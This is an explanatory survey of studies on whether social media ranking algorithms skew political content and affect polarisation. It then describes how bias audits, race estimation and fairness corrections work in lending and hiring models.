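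These studies all measure content skew. They cannot show that a platform favours a party on purpose, because one side may post more, or post things that attract more reactions. The TikTok result also shows how skew differs from a filter bubble, since the Democratic accounts saw more of the opposing party's content than the Republican accounts did.

### Whether people watch like scripts

A more basic objection to automated accounts is that they don't use YouTube the way people do. A script may follow the top recommendation 20 times in a row. Someone who follows it half the time would do that about once in a million attempts. People also search, return to channels they like and arrive through links from other sites.

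In a 2024 study, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used bots to compare YouTube's recommendations with real people's choices. The bots first watched the videos in a real person's history, so YouTube treated each bot like that person. One bot then continued with what the person had watched next, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. During the period studied, the bots that followed recommendations ended up, on average, with less partisan videos than the real viewer had chosen. The difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan material.

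Studies of viewing records reached similar conclusions. In 2021 Hosseinmardi's team analysed the browsing of more than 300,000 Americans between 2016 and 2019 and found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused people to watch far-right videos. Those who watched them tended to read similar material elsewhere on the web. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues followed 1,181 people in 2020. Only 6% visited an extremist channel, and most of the viewing came from a few people who already held strong racial or gender resentments and often subscribed to the channels.

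This is fairly strong evidence against the popular claim that YouTube leads ordinary viewers step by step into extremism. It is less conclusive about the platform's earlier years, because YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend less "borderline" content, and the 2020 records were collected after the system had changed. Panels of volunteers may also miss the few people most at risk. A recommender that moves the average viewer towards the centre could still help a committed extremist find more extremist channels.

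### Segregation on Facebook

Viewing records can also show at which stage political separation arises. Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues, working with Meta, studied political news seen by 208 million US adults on Facebook around the 2020 election. They compared the news available from people's friends, Pages and Groups with the news that appeared in their feeds and the news they clicked, liked or shared.

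Liberal and conservative audiences were already far apart in the news available to them, further apart in what they saw, and furthest apart in what they engaged with. Pages and Groups contributed more to this separation than friends did. Liberals had no equivalent to the sizeable part of the news that almost only conservatives saw, which included most of the stories that Meta's fact-checkers had rated false.

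The increase in separation from available to visible news fits the feedback loop described earlier, in which a feed learns from what people engage with. But the whole increase cannot be attributed to the algorithm, because some users log in more often or scroll further, which changes what they see, and the ranking partly reflects their earlier choices. Separation in news reading is also not the same as hostility.

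### What Twitter's ranking favoured

Twitter had unusually good evidence of the effects of its ranking, because from 2016 it kept a random group of users on a chronological feed. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, most of whom worked at Twitter, used this group to study posts by national legislators in seven countries in 2020. They defined amplification as the increase in a party's reach among users with the ranked feed, compared with the chronological group. Amplification of 0% means ranking made no difference, and 100% means it doubled the party's reach.

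Ranking amplified politicians of every major party, but in six of the seven countries it amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada it amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%, and in Britain the Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112%. Parties at the extremes did not gain more than moderate ones, which counts against the idea that ranking simply rewards extremism. The researchers could not explain why the right did better. If the system treated both as engagement, angry replies from the left could have produced the same result as enthusiasm from the right.

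Smitha Milli and colleagues came closer to measuring hostility. In February 2023 they collected the top posts from the ranked feeds of 806 Twitter users, along with the newest posts from the accounts those users followed, and asked the users about each post.

| Share of political posts that... | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| expressed anger | 62% | 52% |
| contained hostility to the other side | 46% | 38% |

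Users also said that the political posts selected by the ranking made them feel worse about their opponents. In Milli's data, the political posts themselves were more hostile, which complicates the suggestion by Piccardi and colleagues that ranking amplifies hostility mainly by showing more political content in general.

Users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but they did not prefer its political posts to those in the chronological feed. When Milli and colleagues reordered the posts by what users said they wanted to see, the feed contained less anger and hostility. It also contained less criticism of the user's own side, so it could have strengthened an echo chamber. Clicks and stated preferences are both imperfect guides to what would reduce hostility.

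The study measured reactions to single posts, so it doesn't show whether people who feel worse about opponents after reading one become more polarised over months. Stray and colleagues cite research by Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, who questioned people repeatedly in daily life and found that using Twitter was associated with higher affective polarisation and lower well-being in the short term. Twitter may cause these changes, but people may also open it when politics is already annoying them. Only experiments that change real users' feeds can distinguish between these explanations.

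### National trends

Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared surveys from 12 wealthy democracies over about four decades. Affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards opposing parties, rose fastest in the United States and more slowly in five other countries. It fell in the remaining six, including Germany and Sweden, although people there also took up the internet and social media. These declines are evidence that social media is not the main cause, since polarisation should otherwise have risen wherever people adopted it.

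The same economists had found in 2017 that polarisation within the United States had grown most among the groups least likely to use the internet and social media, particularly older people. Social media feeds could still be responsible if hostility spreads from them to television and politicians, but cable news and changes in the parties themselves would explain the pattern more directly.

National comparisons of polarisation are imprecise. Surveys cover different parties in different countries, and the long period includes many years before ranked feeds existed, so a recent effect could be hard to see. Stray and colleagues also cite evidence of long-term increases outside the United States. The trends are hard to reconcile with social media as the main cause everywhere, but it may still have worsened polarisation in countries where parties, broadcasters and voters were already moving apart.

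## Field experiments on social media feeds

In field experiments, researchers give randomly chosen users a different feed and compare them with other users. If the two groups' feelings about their political opponents later differ by more than chance would produce, the feed is the likely cause.

Experiments that switched or adjusted a platform's own algorithm have found no detectable effect on affective polarisation, while those that used browser extensions to reorder posts by their content have found small effects.

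### Three changes to Facebook's feed in 2020

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta researchers and outside academics altered the feeds of consenting users in three experiments. Each lasted three months, according to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023).

One experiment, with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. Many critics of ranking favour this change, and it is one way to meet the EU's requirement that very large platforms offer a feed without profiling. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, the share from untrustworthy sources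 rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil content fell by almost half, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). The chronological feed had no significant effect on affective polarisation, disagreement over issues or political knowledge.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the echo chamber theory more directly in a second experiment, with 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, Facebook moved everything from like-minded friends, Pages and groups further down the feed, including non-political posts. The researchers used the strongest setting that would not leave some people's feeds nearly empty.

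| Source of the posts people saw | Normal feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

More of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning than to sources on the other side. Participants also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly offset the change.

Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable change in any of the eight political attitudes they had chosen in advance, which included affective polarisation, extremity of political views and belief in false claims. They could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the eight. An effect of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. None of the 272 subgroup comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing, including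 those for people whose feeds had been the most like-minded.

In the third experiment, Facebook removed all reshared posts from the feeds of some of the roughly 23,000 participants. This reduced the amount of political news they saw, including news from untrustworthy sources. The time they spent on Facebook fell by about 5%, judging by figures in Iyer's summary. Polarisation did not change significantly, but there was some evidence that participants knew less about the news, which suggests that resharing had also spread reliable reporting.

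### Emergency measures and Meta's role

Facebook changed its normal algorithm during these experiments, introducing temporary emergency measures around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In a 2024 critique of the chronological feed experiment, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued that these measures had reduced misinformation in the control group's feeds, so readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm was better than a chronological feed at keeping misinformation out. The original researchers accepted that a different algorithm might have produced different results, but stood by their comparison with the one Facebook was using at the time.

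The critique most weakens the finding about untrustworthy content. It matters less for polarisation, though it limits what the null result shows. The experiment compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that Facebook had deliberately toned down for part of the period. A chronological feed might have looked better against the ranking Facebook used in a normal year.

Critics also questioned how independent the project was. The academics took no pay from Meta, had the final say over the analysis and published their plans in advance, and Meta could not block their results. But Michael Wagner, a professor the project appointed as its observer, wrote that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". He still judged the studies rigorous and carefully checked. His complaint was mainly about which questions the researchers could ask.

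Three months of a different feed might also not undo the effects of earlier years on Facebook. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge this, though they found no sign that results differed between newer and longer-term users. For ethical reasons, they only reduced like-minded content, and increasing it could have had a larger effect.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching users in both directions between X's ranked "For you" feed and its chronological "Following" feed. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active US users to stay on a randomly chosen feed for about seven weeks. They did not need the company's help because X let users choose their own feed.

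Before the study, 76% of the participants had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. Random assignment therefore moved some chronological-feed users to the ranked feed and some ranked-feed users to the chronological one. The table compares each of these groups with people who kept their original feed.

| | Stayed chronological | Algorithm switched on | Stayed on algorithm | Algorithm switched off |
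|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved an overall index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no significant effect, and that estimate is precise enough to rule out an equal shift in the opposite direction, so the difference between the two results is not just due to sample size.

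Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry mainly to the accounts people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts from political activists made up 27.3% of the ranked feed, compared with 21.5% of the chronological one, while posts from news organisations made up 11.3%, compared with 26.7%.

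People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. The researchers found that, at the end of the study, a chronological feed would have shown these people 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it would have shown people who had never switched. Participants who started on the ranked feed had presumably followed such accounts since long before the study, so switching it off changed less for them.

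This evidence comes only from the 2,387 participants who shared the lists of accounts they followed and the 599 who ran the extension at the end. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also slightly older than the rest, and more likely to be white and to have degrees. Adjusting for these differences did not change the result, but people who deliberately avoid an algorithm might respond to it differently for reasons that no survey recorded.

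Switching the algorithm on or off did not change affective polarisation. A combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation moved by −0.004 standard deviations when the algorithm was switched on and by 0.002 when it was switched off. This matters for interpreting the Meta experiments, because lasting changes in whom people follow could explain why switching a feed off leaves opinions unchanged, but not why switching one on left hostility unchanged.

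The shift in opinions may still have increased ideological polarisation, because it seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. If so, the algorithm widened the gap between the two sides' opinions without making either side dislike the other more. The sample was too small to test this difference between the groups reliably.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

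Switching between two feeds changes many things at once, including the mix of news, entertainment and politics. A browser extension lets researchers change one kind of post and leave most of the feed unchanged.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. The journal Science published the final version in November 2025. Each time a participant opened the "For you" feed, the extension sent the posts to a server, which picked out the political ones. A language model then checked each political post for eight features:

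- hostility to the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep one's distance from the other side
- biased judgement of politicised facts

A post counted as hostile or antidemocratic if it had at least four of these. A simple insult aimed at the other party would usually not meet this high threshold.

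The study had two experiments, each with its own control group. One moved such posts far down the feed, and the other added more of them, taken from other participants' feeds and chosen to match the user's own politics. After a three-day baseline, the altered feeds ran for seven days. The table gives the results from the earlier version of Piccardi and colleagues' paper.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
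|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure compared with control group | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so neither experiment would be very convincing alone. Together they are much stronger, because if hostile posts had no effect, the chance of both experiments giving significant results in the predicted directions would be about one in 1,600. The published version reports no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans.

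Participants probably did not simply give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. About three-quarters said the extension had made no noticeable difference to their experience, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team had avoided removing any posts because of possible concerns about censorship.

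The two effects are similar in size, even though a 91% cut is a far bigger change than a 23% rise. Perhaps people react more strongly to additional hostile posts than to missing ones, or perhaps the inserted posts were unusually provocative. The estimates are also so imprecise that the true effects could differ several-fold.

The experiment was short. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth the day after it ended and do not know how long the change lasted. The effects on anger and sadness appeared only in questions placed inside the feed and had faded by the final survey.

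### Five rankers and the idea of bridging

In March 2026, Stray and colleagues reported a longer and larger test of this approach. Their extension ran on Facebook, Reddit and X for 9,386 people between September 2024 and February 2025. Each person had either the normal feeds or one of five alternative rankers. Three rankers came from a competition in which academics judged other researchers' designs, and the organisers chose the other two.

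Several of these designs draw on bridging-based ranking, which orders items by how well they are received, or are predicted to be received, across political divides. The "Diverse Approval" ranker is the most direct version. It removed posts about political and social issues and replaced them with ones that a language model expected both parties to like. The model rated from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post qualified only if both ratings were at least 3, and its bridging score was the lower of the two:

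bridging score = min(Republican rating, Democratic rating)

The bridging score is the lower of a post's ratings from Democrats and Republicans, so a post that one side dislikes scores low even if the other side loves it. For example, if Democrats would give one post a 5 and Republicans would give it a 1, while both would give another post a 3, both posts average 3 but their bridging scores are 1 and 3. X uses a related idea in Community Notes, its system for attaching corrections to posts, but relies on ratings by real users. Stray and colleagues used a language model's predictions about readers and did not systematically check them.

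The two "Uprank Bridging" rankers judge the text itself. Software from Jigsaw, a Google unit, estimated how strongly each post or comment showed six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. The simpler ranker ordered items by the average of the six. The other one also subtracted points for hostile or manipulative language:

score = bridging − ½ × manipulation − ½ × toxicity

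"Manipulation" here covers fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined measure of outrage, scapegoating and alienation. A well-argued but insulting post might score 0.5 for bridging, 0.4 for manipulation and 0.6 for toxicity. The simpler ranker would give it 0.5, while the other would subtract 0.2 for manipulation and 0.3 for toxicity, leaving zero.

"Challenging Stereotypes" replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that went against expectations, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician. "Add News" inserted posts from 95 reliable news organisations across the political spectrum, matched to topics the user already saw. The inserted posts made up at most 15% of the feed.

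### Results of the five rankers

The researchers measured affective polarisation with an index that combined the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. Across all five rankers, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations compared with the normal feeds, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. On the thermometer alone, the gap between ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees.

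| Ranker | Change in polarisation index (standard deviations) | Change in time on X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 (significant) | +0.48 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | +0.36 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.51 |
| Add News | −0.044 (significant) | +0.19 |

Only two of the effects on polarisation were significant at the 5% level. Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to the original idea of bridging, had the smallest effect. This is weak evidence against bridging because the margins of error are too wide to say which ranker worked best. Diverse Approval also started about a month later than the two Uprank Bridging rankers and replaced only political posts.

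Add News was designed mainly to inform people, but it reduced polarisation without raising scores on a news quiz. In an earlier experiment, Ro'ee Levy asked people to subscribe to news outlets from the other political side, which also reduced polarisation slightly, by about one degree.

Across the five rankers, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The increase on X, roughly a tenth, suggests that X had not already found the feed that best holds users' attention. People usually assume that platforms have done so, and that any change for the public's benefit must therefore reduce the time users spend. Piccardi and colleagues had found no significant effect on time spent or on the rate at which people liked and reposted.

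With the new feeds, however, users' scores fell on an index of good and bad experiences on the platforms, based on questions such as whether they had recently learned something useful or seen something bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. Both added unfamiliar sources to the feed, and users may have missed posts from accounts they had chosen to follow, or disliked being contradicted.

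There was no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side, support for political violence or beliefs about the other side's support for violence. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The result on violence matters because people worry about affective polarisation in large part because they fear violence and damage to democracy. A feed could make people slightly warmer towards their opponents without reducing either risk.

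### How secure the small effects are

The polarisation result is statistically fragile. The fall of 1.5 degrees is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3 degrees to a tiny rise. The evidence for the index is stronger, with a p-value of roughly 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 50. But the researchers had registered ten main outcomes, and the polarisation result would not remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests.

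The result is more credible because the researchers planned in advance to pool the rankers and all five effects point the same way. But that agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five rankers share a control group. If people with normal feeds became slightly more hostile by chance, all five rankers would appear to help.

Many people also dropped out. About 17,100 installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey in January. Only 53% of the 9,386 answered at least one follow-up survey, so the evidence on changes in attitude comes from around 5,000 people. Dropout would bias the comparison if, for example, the angriest users left one group more often than another. Stray and colleagues checked for this and found nearly identical response rates in every group. They cannot show that the rankers would have the same effect on people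 who removed the extension within a week.

The participants were not typical users either. About 62% of Stray and colleagues' sample and 66% of Piccardi and colleagues' were Democrats or leaned Democratic. This probably matters little for the average result, since neither team found that the effect on polarisation clearly differed by party. It matters more that Piccardi and colleagues excluded people who see little political content, about a quarter of those they screened. The average effect across all X users would therefore probably be smaller than two degrees.

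Neither extension worked on phones, and participants in the study by Stray and colleagues spent an average of only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser with the extension. Replacing someone's whole feed could therefore have a larger effect, though additional friendlier posts may have less effect than the first ones.

It is also unclear how well the result holds outside X. Among people who had not used X before the study, the index fell by only 0.015 standard deviations, which was not significant. But excluding only those who used X for more than five minutes a week left the estimate at 0.027. The safest reading is that the experiment does not show whether the effect differs between platforms.

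The funding is another reason for caution. Jigsaw helped to fund the two rankers built on its own software, and one of these was among the two rankers that worked. But the researchers registered their main analyses before those rankers went live, which limits how far they could choose favourable analyses afterwards.

### Two degrees in context

Both teams compare their effects with the long-term rise in affective polarisation in the United States, about 0.6 degrees a year. At that rate, Stray and colleagues' 1.5-degree effect equals about two and a half years of the rise, and Piccardi and colleagues put their effects at three years or a little more.

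The comparison is useful, but it does not mean that the feed undid whatever had happened in those years, or that its effect would grow by the same amount every year. In Stray and colleagues' sample the average gap was about 40 degrees, so a fall of 1.5 degrees would leave more than 96% of it. If the old trend continued, a one-off change of this size would no longer be visible in national surveys within three years.

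The two experiments also measured slightly different things. Piccardi and colleagues report warmth towards the other party. Stray and colleagues report the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties, and about half of the change in their index came from people cooling towards their own side. Warmth towards opponents therefore probably rose by less than one degree. Some people would count lower enthusiasm for one's own party as progress, but it is not what most of them mean by less hostility.

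Other methods have larger effects, at least at first. Stray and colleagues cite a review of experiments that tried to reduce partisan hostility through methods such as conversations and correcting misperceptions. The average shift was 5.4 degrees, but most of the experiments were single sessions, and the effects may fade. A platform could apply a new ranking to everybody indefinitely, so a small effect might matter more than a large one that lasts a week. Stray and colleagues measured attitudes after about three or four months of treatment, while the altered feeds were still running. This supports the idea that the effect persists under continued use, but nobody knows what happens when the treatment stops.

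### What changes when everyone's feed changes

All these experiments altered the feeds of a few thousand people on platforms with many millions of users. This lets researchers compare individuals but not measure effects that occur only when a whole platform changes.

Suppose a commentator has 100,000 followers, and ten of them are in an experiment that moves his angriest posts down their feeds. He still gets almost the same number of replies and likes, so he has no reason to write differently. If the platform made the change for all users, his angry posts might lose half their audience, and he might tone them down.

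A second gap is that the experiments don't fully account for how participants and their friends affect each other's feeds. Someone who becomes a little less hostile may share fewer hostile posts, which would improve other people's feeds. In the chronological feed experiment, participants still saw posts that their friends had found through the ordinary algorithm and shared, so ranking influenced some of what was in their feeds.

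Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to work better than their experiment, which is plausible but not guaranteed. People whose posts lose readers could learn to write posts that the software rates as compassionate but that still attack the other side, just as website owners learned to write for search engines. They could also move to a rival platform and take their most partisan followers with them. To test any of this, a platform would need to change the feeds of entire communities, such as randomly chosen cities or groups of closely connected users, and compare what people in them write and feel.

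### Why some experiments found an effect and others did not

The experiment on like-minded sources is the easiest to reconcile with the extension studies, because it barely changed how much hostility people saw. The average participant saw about 8.4 uncivil posts a day with the normal feed and 7.2 with the altered one. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, participants would normally have seen about 17 hostile or antidemocratic posts a day, and those in the reduced group saw one or two. The two studies define hostility differently, but the second reduction was much larger. Facebook's definition of like-minded content also includes non-political posts, such as a friend's holiday photographs, and moving these down the feed is unlikely to change anyone's opinion of Republicans.

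That explanation works less well for Facebook's chronological feed, which cut uncivil content by almost half but had no detectable effect. But the feed also showed people more political content and more material from untrustworthy sources, which may have cancelled out the benefit. Politics made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, so there was less political content for either change to affect than in the feeds of politically active X users.

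The null result on X is harder to explain. Gauthier and colleagues found that politics made up about 50% of the ranked feed and 47% of the chronological one. Multiplying these shares by Milli and colleagues' figures for hostility in political posts, 46% and 38%, suggests that ranking raised the number of hostile posts by about 30%. In Piccardi and colleagues' second experiment, exposure to hostile posts rose by only 23%, and feelings cooled by 2.5 degrees. If these estimates are right, switching X's algorithm on for seven weeks should have made people noticeably more hostile.

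Part of the explanation may be that Milli and colleagues counted milder posts as hostile than Piccardi and colleagues did. Ranking could add many mildly hostile posts but few extreme ones. Chance may also have inflated Piccardi and colleagues' estimate. When a small experiment only just reaches significance, its estimate is usually too high, because a lower estimate would not have been significant. Piccardi and colleagues' confidence intervals include effects as small as 0.2 degrees, and the larger and longer experiment by Stray and colleagues found a smaller effect. Most of these results are reasonably consistent if the true effect of an ordinary change in hostile content is around one degree or less.

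Experiments in which people leave a platform also suggest that ranking accounts for only part of a platform's effect on polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which giving up Facebook reduced political polarisation. People who quit lose the accounts they follow, the arguments in the comments and the habit of checking, all of which remain when only the order of posts changes.

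## How bias audits and corrections work in practice

A bias audit is a structured test of whether a decision system's outputs or errors differ between groups. The auditor has to make a series of choices, and most of them can change the result.

### The steps of an audit

A bank auditing a model that approves or refuses personal loans must first decide which decision to test. The model may be one step of several, and small gaps compound. If a marketing tool invites Black customers to apply at 85% of the white rate, and the model then approves Black applicants at 85% of the white rate, each step passes the four-fifths rule. The whole process fails, because its ratio is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) examined 15 US legal actions in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* and listed this cascading bias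 among the problems that researchers have neglected. The bank must also decide whether to count people or applications, and whether to test each type of loan separately, since pooling can hide a gap, as it did in the pymetrics records.

The next step is to get access, which determines what an auditor can test. If she sees only the decisions, she can compare approval rates. If she also has data on who repaid, she can compare error rates and calibration, though only among people who got loans. With the model itself, she can change one input and see whether the score changes, or retrain the model without that input. Outside auditors often have less access. Most employers lease their hiring software from vendors, and *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's audit law by Wright and colleagues, notes that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's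 training data or the tool's inner workings.

The auditor then has to find out who belongs to which group, which is often the hardest part, and choose a measure, preferably before seeing any results. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people involved in fair lending at US financial institutions, some of whom described using the impact ratio together with the standardised mean difference. The latter is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If white applicants average 640 points and Black applicants 600, and the standard deviation is 80, the standardised difference is 0.5. Unlike the impact ratio, this measure does not depend on where the bank sets its cut-off.

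The next step is to run significance tests and correct for the number of tests. The correction matters in lending because lenders have to consider a "2 by 7 matrix" of demographic groups, as one engineer told Black and colleagues.

If a gap remains, the auditor looks for a cause, such as a bad label, scarce data on one group or an input that acts as a proxy. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lender and found that loans to Black borrowers and to men were less profitable than loans to other groups. This suggests that the lender had treated both groups relatively favourably. The cause, which an auditor could not have found by comparing approval rates alone, was poor calibration. The lender's model underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of lending to women.

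Finally, the auditor reports the results. A useful report includes the dates of the data, the number of people in each group, the number whose group is unknown, and every measure the auditor tried.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

Lenders rarely know their customers' race, except in mortgage lending, where applicants may disclose it. Many therefore estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods:

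P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose half of the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The chance that the applicant is Black is then (0.5 × 4)/(0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1), or 80%. For a neighbour with a surname whose holders are 10% Black and 90% white, it is about 31%. The formula assumes that, within each racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

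Random errors in these estimates make a gap look smaller. Suppose a bank approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If 20% of the people it labels Black are really white, and 5% of those it labels white are really Black, the measured rates are 59% for white applicants and 48% for Black applicants. The ratio rises to 0.81, so the bank appears to pass the four-fifths rule.

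Errors related to income can instead make the gap look larger, because the method identifies Black people most easily in mostly Black neighbourhoods, which are often poorer. Suppose a bank approves 60% of 4,000 white applicants, 40% of 500 Black applicants in such neighbourhoods and 56% of 500 Black applicants elsewhere. The true ratio of Black to white approval rates is 0.80. If the method labels only the Black applicants in mostly Black neighbourhoods as Black and counts the other 500 as white, the measured ratio is 0.67.

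Some auditors use the estimated probabilities of race directly, counting a person with an 80% chance of being Black as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. This avoids assigning each person to a single race, but each group's results still include outcomes from people in the other group. A bank can check the size of the error by applying the method to mortgage customers who have stated their race, though these customers may differ from its other borrowers.

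Because regulators accept BISG, many lenders that were nervous about asking applicants their race can now test for bias. Black and colleagues think this acceptance has also given lenders a reason not to collect better data. Lenders have no comparable method for most other traits, such as disability.

Audits of hiring tools usually leave out anyone whose race or sex is unknown. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 such audits published because of the New York law, and 83% lacked this information for some applicants. It also calculated how much these gaps could change the results. Suppose a tool selects 55% of white applicants and 200 of 400 Black applicants, and the race of another 100 applicants is unknown. If all 100 are Black, the Black selection rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, depending on how many of them were selected. The impact ratio,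 which here is the Black selection rate divided by the white one, could then range from 0.73 to 1.09.

By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same racial mix as the others, the share fell to 28%.

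### Corrections and their costs

Developers can correct a gap before, during or after training.

Reweighting changes how much each past case counts. Suppose recruiters interviewed 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, or 45% of all applicants. A developer can count each interviewed woman as 1.5 people (45/30) and each interviewed man as 0.75, and adjust the rejected applicants in the same way. In the weighted data, recruiters appear to have interviewed 45% of each sex. Reweighting takes little effort and works with almost any model. If the original gap came from prejudice, the weighted data may be more accurate, but if it came from real differences in qualifications, the model will now misjudge both groups. Reweighting also doesn't guarantee equal results. Amsterdam's reweighted fraud model showed the reverse bias in live use.

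A developer can instead add a penalty for unequal results to the quantity that training minimises:

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

Setting λ to zero removes the penalty and produces an ordinary model. Raising it shrinks the gap but usually makes the model less accurate. Adjusting λ gives the developer more control than reweighting, but the developer has to choose which gap to penalise, and groups left out of the formula may end up worse off.

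The most direct correction is to set a different threshold for each group. A bank could require a score of 620 from white applicants and 600 from Black applicants, then adjust the two numbers until approval rates or error rates match, without retraining its scoring model. But two people with a score of 610 would then get different decisions because of their race, which is disparate treatment. For employment tests, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids different cut-offs by race or sex.

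Many lenders extend this worry to every correction that uses data on race, even when the finished model does not use race as an input. Black and colleagues disagree with this reading of the law, but found that it strongly affects what lenders do. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* corrected the online lender's miscalibration by giving the model each borrower's race and sex, which the lenders' reading would also rule out.

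### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Lenders are more comfortable with another approach, which is to build many models without using race and then choose among them. This works because models can be equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. A model that performs similarly with a smaller disparity is called a less discriminatory algorithm.

In this invented example, a bank tests models on 500 white and 500 Black past applicants whose race and repayment records it knows. In each group, 300 people repaid. The current model's inputs include the length of an applicant's credit history and their years at the same address.

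| Model | Wrong decisions | Defaulters approved | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 100 | 30 | 320 | 240 | 0.75 |
| Without years at address | 103 | 34 | 315 | 250 | 0.79 |
| Without length of credit history | 124 | 52 | 310 | 270 | 0.87 |
| Rent payments in place of credit history | 100 | 30 | 285 | 275 | 0.96 |

The second and third models come from removing one input at a time, which lenders call drop-one analysis. The second barely helps, and the third reduces the gap but approves many more people who default. A bank that stopped after this analysis could truthfully report that it had found no good alternative.

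The fourth model approves as many loans as the current one, with the same number of defaults. But the current model refuses 60 Black and ten white applicants who would have repaid, while the fourth refuses 40 Black and 30 white applicants who would have. The bank found the fourth model only by trying a new source of data as well as removing old ones.

The change costs the bank nothing, but 35 fewer white applicants get loans. The estimate is also uncertain. With 500 people in each group, chance alone typically moves the gap between approval rates by about three percentage points. If a bank tries 1,000 models and picks the one with the smallest gap, that gap will be small partly by chance, so the bank should test the model again on applicants it did not use in the search.

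According to Upturn's *Across the Field*, Emily Black, Pauline Kim and colleagues argue that companies using algorithms in housing, employment and credit should have a duty to search for less discriminatory models and adopt them. This duty would need a rule on how hard companies must search and how much accuracy they must give up. US lenders already make both decisions, mostly without a rule.

### What fair-lending teams do

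US lenders have had to avoid discrimination in credit for about 50 years. Their programmes for doing so are probably the longest-running attempt to make algorithms fair, but outsiders know little about them because regulators' examinations are confidential. The interviews by Black and colleagues provide the first empirical account of these programmes.

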